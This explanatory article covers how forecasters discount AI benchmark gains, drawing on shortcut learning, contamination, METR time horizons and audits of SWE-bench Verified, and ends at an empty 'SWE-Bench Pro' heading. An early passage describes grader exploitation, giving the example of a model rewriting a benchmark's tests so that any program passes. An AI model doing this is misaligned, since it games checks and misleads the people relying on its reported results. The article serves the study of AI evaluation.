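# Discounting benchmark gains when forecasting real-world AI capability

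## Benchmark scores and what forecasters need from them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmark results are the most plentiful data on AI progress, so forecasters rely on them heavily. They extend the trend in scores across successive models to estimate when AI will be able to do some kind of real work. But a model can improve more on a benchmark than at the work itself. Forecasters therefore discount benchmark gains by reducing a score, or its rate of growth, before using it in a prediction. Occasionally, they should adjust it upward instead.

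The tasks in a benchmark may be exam questions, programming jobs or projects that would take a person all day. The tasks that count towards the result form the test set, and developers should keep them out of a model's training data. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each answer passes. The headline score is the single figure a developer reports for a model, usually the percentage of tasks it passes. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses real problems from open-source software projects, and a program grades the answers.

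David Rein, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, described in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP how benchmark scores usually change over time. Models do very poorly at first. Scores rise as developers improve the models, until the benchmark saturates at 100% or at a somewhat lower "noise ceiling" caused by errors in the benchmark itself. Forecasters use the scores between these two stages. The simplest method is to plot headline scores against release dates, fit a curve and extend it. If the best score rose from 20% to 50% in a year, a forecaster might expect 80% a year later. Most people care less about that score than about what a model that achieved it could do outside the test, and predicting that takes a longer argument.

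### From a passed test to a real job

Take an invented benchmark of 200 faulty programs. The model receives the code and a description of the fault and writes a repair, and the grader runs automatic tests on the result. A model passes 140 of the 200, for a headline score of 70%, and a forecaster concludes that it could take over software maintenance at an insurance company. The conclusion rests on three inferences:

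1. The grader passed the repairs, so the repairs are right.
2. The repairs are right, so the model can repair programs of this kind.
3. The model can repair programs of this kind, so it can do the maintenance job.

Grader exploitation means getting a pass by using a flaw in the test or breaking its rules instead of doing the task, so a pass no longer shows that the answer is right. For example, a model with access to the folder that holds the automatic tests could rewrite them so that any program passes, without fixing the fault in the code. Mistakes in the tests can also make scores unreliable, even without an exploit. Weak tests accept wrong repairs, while overly strict tests make the headline score too low by rejecting good ones.

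Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, makes correct answers weaker evidence of general ability. Suppose 40 of the model's program repairs had been on a public website for years, and the model reproduced them from memory. All 40 work, but they are poor evidence of whether the model can repair a program that nobody has repaired yet.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in the setting the forecast is about, and it undermines the same inference even when the model has not memorised any answers. For example, the people who built the benchmark may have planted each fault by editing one file, so that the faulty file always has the latest date. A model that has learned this pattern can find the faulty file in the benchmark, but the pattern won't help it at the insurance company. New tasks expose contamination because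 the model cannot have memorised them, but they do not expose the shortcut if the same people make them in the same way, since the date still gives away the faulty file.

Even if all of this is in order, the forecast can still fail because of the lab-to-field gap, which is the difference between performance on a test and performance in the real setting it represents. The model makes genuine, good repairs to programs when it gets a clear description of the fault. But at the insurance company, the description is a customer's complaint that "the form is broken again", two departments disagree about what the form should do, and the repair must fit a system that only one colleague understands.

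Psychologists met these problems long ago when testing people. They use the term construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes two more terms from psychology. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out part of the skill, as the repair benchmark leaves out the vague complaint. Construct irrelevance means that something other than the skill affects the result, as the file dates do.

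### Why equal gains are hard to compare

Even a sound benchmark may be a poor measure of how much a model has improved. A benchmark might have 100 tasks, of which 20 are easy, 60 are of nearly the same medium difficulty, and 20 are very hard. A small improvement could let a model solve all 60 medium tasks, raising its score from 20% to 80%. A much larger improvement might then add only five points. On a graph, progress would seem to jump and then stall because of the choice of tasks.

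Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that to say whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, one needs a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. The percentage of tasks completed is not such a scale. Someone who gets six answers right out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four, and scores of zero and 100% rarely mean complete inability and complete mastery. The model with the higher score is probably the better one, so scores are usually enough to rank models, but not to extrapolate their progress.

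Statisticians often convert percentages into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. On that scale, the steps from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% are equal. The research group Epoch AI uses a similar conversion to combine many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis objects that the size of each step then depends on the assumed curve rather than on the models, and that other curves can fit the data just as well. The objection is correct, but Lewis also finds that the choice of curve has little effect on the broad picture. The harder problem is that equal steps on such a scale need not reflect equal gains in the ability behind the answers.

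### Time horizons

METR measured models in human working time, a unit that people already understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, was to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task was to work out conversion rules from examples and write a program that used them to convert data from one format to another. An eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

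The calculation begins with people. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. Where it had no usable human time, it relied on an estimate. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

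$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted for each model. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, a model would pass 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a somewhat wider gap than the fourfold one in this example, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

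They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. A straight line on this plot means a constant doubling time, which they estimated at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Extending the line to 167 hours, a month of human work, gave a central date of mid-2029. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are still improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure.

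People often misread time horizons. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI with a two-hour horizon may also fail some two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

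"Human time" also means the time taken by someone skilled but new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that, on problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Horizons also vary by subject. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a later METR note that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software.

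Horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. The same note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20. A larger task suite narrowed such intervals, but METR (2026) acknowledged when releasing it that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. The fitted curve can also lower a model's horizon when the model does better on short tasks. In a study of its modelling choices, METR (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to fit failures on easy tasks.

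The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves, because an error that affects all models alike mostly cancels out of the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

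Hours are easier to grasp than percentages, but they do not fully solve the problem of the scale. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that some tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, and others the reverse, so human time cannot account for every gain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how much this matters in METR's data, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Long-range forecasts are about tasks longer than those in the suite, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the roughly straight relation should hold for them.

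### What the forecast is about

Forecasters can start from the same horizon and predict what a model can do at best, how useful it is in practice, or how it will affect the economy. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes an account of validity that Messick proposed in 1989 and Kane later refined. On their view, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that link a measurement to its interpretation and use, so the same score may support one forecast but not another.

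A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know the best a model can do. An attacker can often try ten times and keep the attempt that works, so discounting the score for unreliability would be a mistake in those cases. If the testers did a poor job of elicitation (choosing the prompts, tools and computing budget that bring out a model's best performance), the score needs correcting upwards.

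A software company instead wants to know how many times faster its staff will work with AI than without it, which researchers call uplift. Uplift depends heavily on reliability. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, according to the METR note, and doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI takes over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Converting a horizon into uplift would require measuring the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and coding by hand.

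METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) directly examines AI's effect on research speed. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

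The gap between best performance and everyday use can be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with the lengths of tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the benchmark-based figures from the Epoch index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The gap still matters for predicting how much work those companies will hand to AI next year. But dividing an estimate of a model's best performance by 33 would make no sense, because the companies' figures also reflect how messy the work is.

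Economic forecasters also need to know what a model costs to run, how fast firms adopt it, and how much of each job consists of tasks it can do. The number of tasks a model passes is a weak guide to their value. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate, a result that the METR note's author could not explain. Forecasters who predict adoption from past records should not also mark down the benchmark score for the friction of real workplaces, because those records already reflect much of it.

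## Shortcuts in the data

Real benchmarks contain cues like the file dates in the invented repair benchmark, and researchers have measured how much such cues add to scores. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many known cases under the name "shortcut learning", in which a model learns a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in more demanding conditions, such as real use.

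Their simplest demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network trained on them correctly sorted new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the layout, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned positions rather than shapes.

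Ordinary training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on labelled examples. Any feature that separates the labels will do that, so nothing favours the shapes. Position worked, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Once an easy cue accounts for most of the labels, few errors remain to push the network towards a harder rule. Developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, so the cue predicts the answers in both. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because if most photographs of cows show grass, most of the new ones will too.

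### Removing part of the input

Researchers can look for shortcuts by removing something that the task should require and seeing how far a model's score falls. They delete the same part of every question and leave the answer options and grading unchanged. They call the model's score on what is left a partial-input baseline. If this score is clearly higher than the score for always giving the most common answer, the remaining input must contain clues to the correct answer.

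*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports shortcuts in two datasets for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each question in the SNLI dataset has a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis. The model has to say whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Answering should require the premise, but a simple text classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 67.0% of the time, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%, against 35%.

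The clues came from the way people wrote the questions. Crowd workers received a premise and had to invent a hypothesis for each label. To contradict a premise, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For hypotheses that might or might not be true, they tended to add a purpose or a cause, which made the sentences longer. For hypotheses that followed from the premise, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". They may have picked up this last habit from the instructions, where the worked example for the two dogs was "There are animals outdoors".

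Questions written by language models contain similar shortcuts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also label model-written hypotheses without the premise. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' hypotheses than on human-written ones, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns.

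A partial-input baseline shows that clues exist, but a stronger model given the whole question might not rely on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the SNLI test set into "easy" questions, which their partial-input classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given the whole question scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model used the clues, although the easy questions may also have been easier for other reasons.

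### Turning the cue against the model

A contrast set tests more directly whether a model depends on a cue. Its builder takes a question, makes a small change that reverses the correct answer, and includes both versions, so that a cue appearing in both favours neither answer.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) applied this idea to BERT, a leading language model of the time. Each question gave a claim and a reason, and the model had to choose which of two statements connected them. In one question, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The right connecting statement was that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one was that they all redirect to Google.

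BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. But in 64% of the questions, only one of the two statements contained the word "not", and picking that statement was right 61% of the time. When Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the two statements, BERT still reached 71%.

They then negated every claim, so "Google is not a harmful monopoly" became "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the other statement became the right one. With both versions in the test set, each word appeared equally often in right and wrong statements. BERT's best result fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing. BERT's six-point lead over the partial-input baseline on the original test might have reflected some understanding of arguments, but the new test showed that it did not.

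Partial-input baselines also miss cues that depend on how two parts of a question relate. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI assumed that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. That rule correctly takes "The judge was paid by the actor" to imply "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly draws the same conclusion from "The actor was paid by the judge". In the training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. No hypothesis-only baseline would reveal this shortcut, because a classifier that sees only one sentence cannot compare its words with those of the other.

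The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs. The rule, or a narrower version of it, gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS it scored 95% to 99% where the rule worked and 4% to 16% where it failed. Guessing would have given 50%. Crowd workers scored 75% on the first half and 77% on the second, so the second half was no harder for people.

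The failure was also fairly easy to repair. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the same types to the training data, an increase of about 8%, BERT solved nearly all of HANS. The improvement did not always extend to sentence types left out of the extra training, and BERT still scored 0% on some of them. A forecaster in 2019 had good reason to discount the 84%, but would have been wrong to treat the failure as a fixed limit of the technology.

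### Testing on data from another site

Contrast sets require someone to guess the cue in advance. Researchers who can't guess it can test the model on data that other people collected elsewhere, where an accidental cue is less likely to still predict the right answer.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The model reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's patient care network.

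Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2%) than in the NIH data (1.2%), so ranking patients by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A second network correctly identified the hospital in more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites, partly from metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image.

Zech and colleagues then drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 99% of the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC was 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. A forecaster who saw only the two-hospital results would have seen a large improvement in a system that had, if anything, become worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

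Early systems for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays had an even stronger cue. Their developers had taken all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system and trained another on a second dataset, whose images all came from one region of Spain. AUCs were above 0.99 on images from the training sources but fell to 0.76 and 0.70 when each system was tested on the other dataset, a loss of about half or more of the advantage over guessing.

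To find out what the networks were using, the researchers mapped which parts of each image most affected the prediction. The maps often highlighted the image edges and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image moved the predictions towards the opposite diagnosis, by much more than swapping random patches of the same size. Simpler networks lost as much performance at the new site, so the model's complexity did not cause the drop.

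A test at another site can still miss a cue that both sites share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either might be correlated with COVID-19. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

Such cues depend on how people assembled the dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one kind of cue. The networks detected sharpness and contrast cues to the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but detected no such cues in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A discount measured on one benchmark therefore may not suit another in the same field.

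### From a baseline to a correction

If $S$ is the headline score and $B$ is the partial-input baseline, the simplest correction is to keep only the excess, $S - B$. For the best SNLI model, this is 86.5 − 67.0, or 19.5 points. The model must have answered at least 19.5% of the questions without relying on the clues that the classifier found. This figure isn't an estimate of the model's ability, because even a perfect model would have an excess of only 33 points. The classifier already answers the other 67% of the questions correctly.

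A milder correction looks at the questions that the baseline failed and estimates how many of them the model solved:

$$r = \frac{S - B}{1 - B}$$

For SNLI, $r$ is 19.5 divided by 33, or 59%. This assumes that the full model passed every question the classifier passed. It failed some of them, so its true score on the rest was higher, at 72.7%. One experiment gives corrected scores of 19.5%, 59% and 72.7%. The 72.7% figure is the best of these because it uses results for individual questions. It may still be too low, since many of the hard questions contain clues that point to the wrong answer.

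Subtracting the baseline can badly understate a model's ability when the model uses both the cue and the real evidence. In the pneumonia study, the network's AUC exceeded that of the hospital-only ranking by just 0.07, which would suggest that it detected almost nothing in the lungs. But its AUC was still 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. The opposite error is to trust a benchmark because its baseline is close to chance, since that baseline would not reveal a cue like the one in HANS.

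### Current models without their images

The language results of 2018 and 2019 are a poor guide to the discount for a current model. Researchers then trained their models on each dataset's own training examples, which gave the models ample opportunity to learn its quirks. Today's general models are usually run on a benchmark without such training. The quirks are still in the data, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "nobody" and "never" among the clues to contradiction in SNLI. More informative recent evidence comes from models that take both text and images.

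In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and did not mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal scores, and they often described images they had never received. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, so many of that benchmark's answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions.

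The paper's figures for two successive Google models make it possible to apply the correction over time:

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 16.7 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 39.9 |
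| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 18.6 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 36.7 |

The correction lowers every score but makes the improvement larger. Headline scores rose by 5 to 13 points between the two models, while the excess rose by 18 to 23. A forecaster who had slowed the trend to allow for shortcuts would have moved it in the wrong direction. But two models from one company are weak evidence, and the newer one may have scored lower without images because it more often detected that they were missing and did not answer. The same figures also contradict one of the paper's conclusions, that models always scored more points without the images than the images added. For Gemini 3 Pro, the images added more on both MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA.

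The baseline depends on how researchers measure it. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its score fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Many benchmark designers use that instruction to screen their questions, so they may let through questions that models can answer without the image.

Models can also answer visual questions correctly by luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) introduces a visual benchmark of 522 tasks and reports a model's results on three attempts at each task without the image. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time, so most of its passes were lucky guesses. The result also shows that designers can write visual questions that contain few clues. Other evaluations now include checks for shortcuts from the start. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark paper, includes one test without the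 image and another without the question. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) adds a version that shows the model only the answer options.

Deleting the suspect questions instead of correcting the score creates a new distortion. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% or more that guessing would give on questions with up to five options. Three models guessing at random among five options would together answer about half the questions correctly, so this kind of filter removes many questions only because a model guessed correctly. It also favours questions that these models tend to get wrong. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures. Gururangan and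 colleagues had noticed a related problem in SNLI, where deleting the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a clue to the other labels.

### Cues that also hold in the field

Models can answer some image questions without the image by using general knowledge, which a forecaster need not count as a fault. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) offers a way to separate such knowledge from patterns peculiar to a benchmark, by training a text-only model on part of the benchmark's questions and testing it on the rest. This training raised the score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which both generate questions from templates, so their questions contained learnable patterns. The training added little on MMMU, which covers academic subjects, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, probably by relying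 on knowledge of the subjects. That makes MMMU a weak test of vision, but the same knowledge would help a user whose question came with similar text.

In an interview with the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave described how a system might detect that a patient is elderly and raise its estimate of the chance of COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older patients. DeGrave said that this shortcut "is not wrong per se", but that doctors would not expect it and could not see the system using it. Geirhos and colleagues likewise accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A forecaster can judge a cue by a more definite standard, whether it will still predict the answer where people use the system.

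By that standard, the right score for the pneumonia network depends on the forecast. For sorting a shared queue of patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, with pneumonia rates at each unchanged, the right figure would be 0.931, and the hospital cue would be useful information. For work within Mount Sinai the figure is 0.805, and for a new hospital the best available estimate is the 0.815 from Indiana. A forecaster who subtracted the gain from the hospital cue in all three cases would be too pessimistic about the shared queue.

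Even a cue that holds in every hospital's records can fail in practice. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled with the condition show the tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube and score well at any hospital that tested it on past cases. In an emergency department, it could miss newly arrived patients who had a collapsed lung but no tube yet.

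## Leaked, overused and faulty test sets

Even a benchmark whose questions contain no shortcuts can give a misleading score. Contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions, raises scores. So does overuse, where developers repeatedly tune their models to the same test, even if no model trained on the questions. The benchmark may also be faulty, with wrong answers in its key, unclear tasks or tests that check the wrong thing. These faults can raise or lower scores, and in two widely used programming benchmarks they mostly lowered them.

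### A fresh copy of a mathematics test

Overusing a test set inflates scores because developers can pick the model version that does best on it. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each able to answer 70% of questions of a certain kind, and tests them all on the same 500 questions. By luck alone, the best version will score about 74%. The developer releases that version and reports 74%, although it would get 70% on new questions. Luck usually adds less than this, because versions of one model tend to succeed on the same questions. But developers can also choose training data that resembles the test, which raises the score more than it raises wider ability.

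Researchers can measure contamination and overuse together by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and seeing how far scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems from 2021. Their new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people. The writers saw three GSM8k problems and had to invent one that took the same number of steps. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers dropped any problem for which the two answers differed.

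The comparison depends on the old and new problems being equally hard, so the researchers checked this in several ways. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.4 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

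The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower, whereas the scores of the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of mid-2024 barely fell. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. The developers of the leading models may instead have filtered their training data more carefully, but Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have protected just that one from leaks.

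To separate leaks from other causes of the drop in scores, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test, since models usually assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. This probability had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the drop. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with feedback on each step of its solutions, had one of the largest drops but assigned the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8k problems and showed hardly any drop. Even when a leak is proven, forecasters therefore learn little about how much to correct the score.

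A forecaster who has a matched copy of a benchmark can use the score on the new questions without knowing why it differs from the original score. In 2024, taking 8 points off every model's GSM8k score would have been wrong for the leading models, which matter most to a forecast.

### Wrong labels in security benchmarks

Scores fell much further when researchers cleaned up the data for detecting security flaws in code. In these benchmarks, a model reads a single function, a short unit of a program, and decides whether it is vulnerable. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that most of the wrong labels arose because benchmark builders labelled every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, even if only its spacing had changed. In four large datasets labelled this way, only 25% to 60% of the functions labelled vulnerable really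 were. The share was 24% in CodeXGLUE, even though its builders had used human annotators.

The datasets also leaked, with up to 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in a test set also appearing in the training set. Because the builders split the data at random, a model could also train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version.

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul. They removed duplicates, trained on older code and tested on newer code. They labelled a function vulnerable only if a security fix changed no other function or if the US National Vulnerability Database identified it. Manual checks found that 86% to 92% of these labels were correct.

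The PrimeVul paper measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of real flaws that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 68.26% when trained and tested on BigVul, one of the older datasets. The same detector scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised that to 18.05%, so the bad training data explains about 15 of the 65 lost points. The rest is hard to divide between duplicates, wrong labels and the change in the mix of code. Only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, a smaller share than in the older data, and F1 tends to fall when flaws are rarer.

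Accuracy alone would have hidden the collapse, because StarCoder2's accuracy rose from 96.2% on BigVul to 97.1% on PrimeVul. A program that labelled every function safe would have scored 97.3%. Given a flawed function and its repaired version, GPT-4 labelled both correctly in 12.9% of cases, compared with 22.7% for random guessing.

These figures are for 2024 models, and they may understate what even those models could do with a whole program. Whether a function is safe often depends on code elsewhere, and Ding and colleagues accept that a person would struggle to judge it without seeing that code. PrimeVul was still in use in 2025, when *Learning to Focus* used it to test a way of picking out the relevant lines of code.

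### SWE-bench Verified

The SWE-bench benchmarks had both leaks and faults. Each task comes from a real change to an open-source project, in which a user reported a problem and a programmer submitted a fix with tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that some of these tests fail before the fix and pass after it, while others pass both times and check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model gets the report and the old code but not the tests, and it succeeds if its own fix passes all of them.

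The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from 12 Python software projects. Some tasks were unfair to models because the tests rejected correct fixes or the task descriptions left out essential details. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that about 90% of these 500 would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half came from one project, the web framework Django.

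By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

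In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a good fix didn't need. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so fixes without that function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. For example, one programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematics library at once. The task description included only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

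The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% and thought they were being strict. They had inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems could solve, and rejected 14. Such estimates depend heavily on how closely reviewers look. Both audits also covered only tasks that models tended to fail, a method that finds tests that reject good work but can miss those that accept bad work.

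If no fair attempt could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a best score of 80.9% would leave almost no room for improvement. A forecaster who extended the curve would then have predicted a slowdown in AI programming, when scores were levelling off only because few passable tasks were left.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such an option around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth about six points on the benchmark, as much as the whole rise in scores over the previous six months.

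To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced parts of original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix from little more than the task's ID number. These answers show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores.

Leaks and faulty tests made each other worse. When a test requires a name that the bug report leaves out, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass, while a model that programs better but has never seen the fix will probably fail. As models solved the fair tasks, more of the remaining gains depended on memorized fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

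### SWE-Bench Pro

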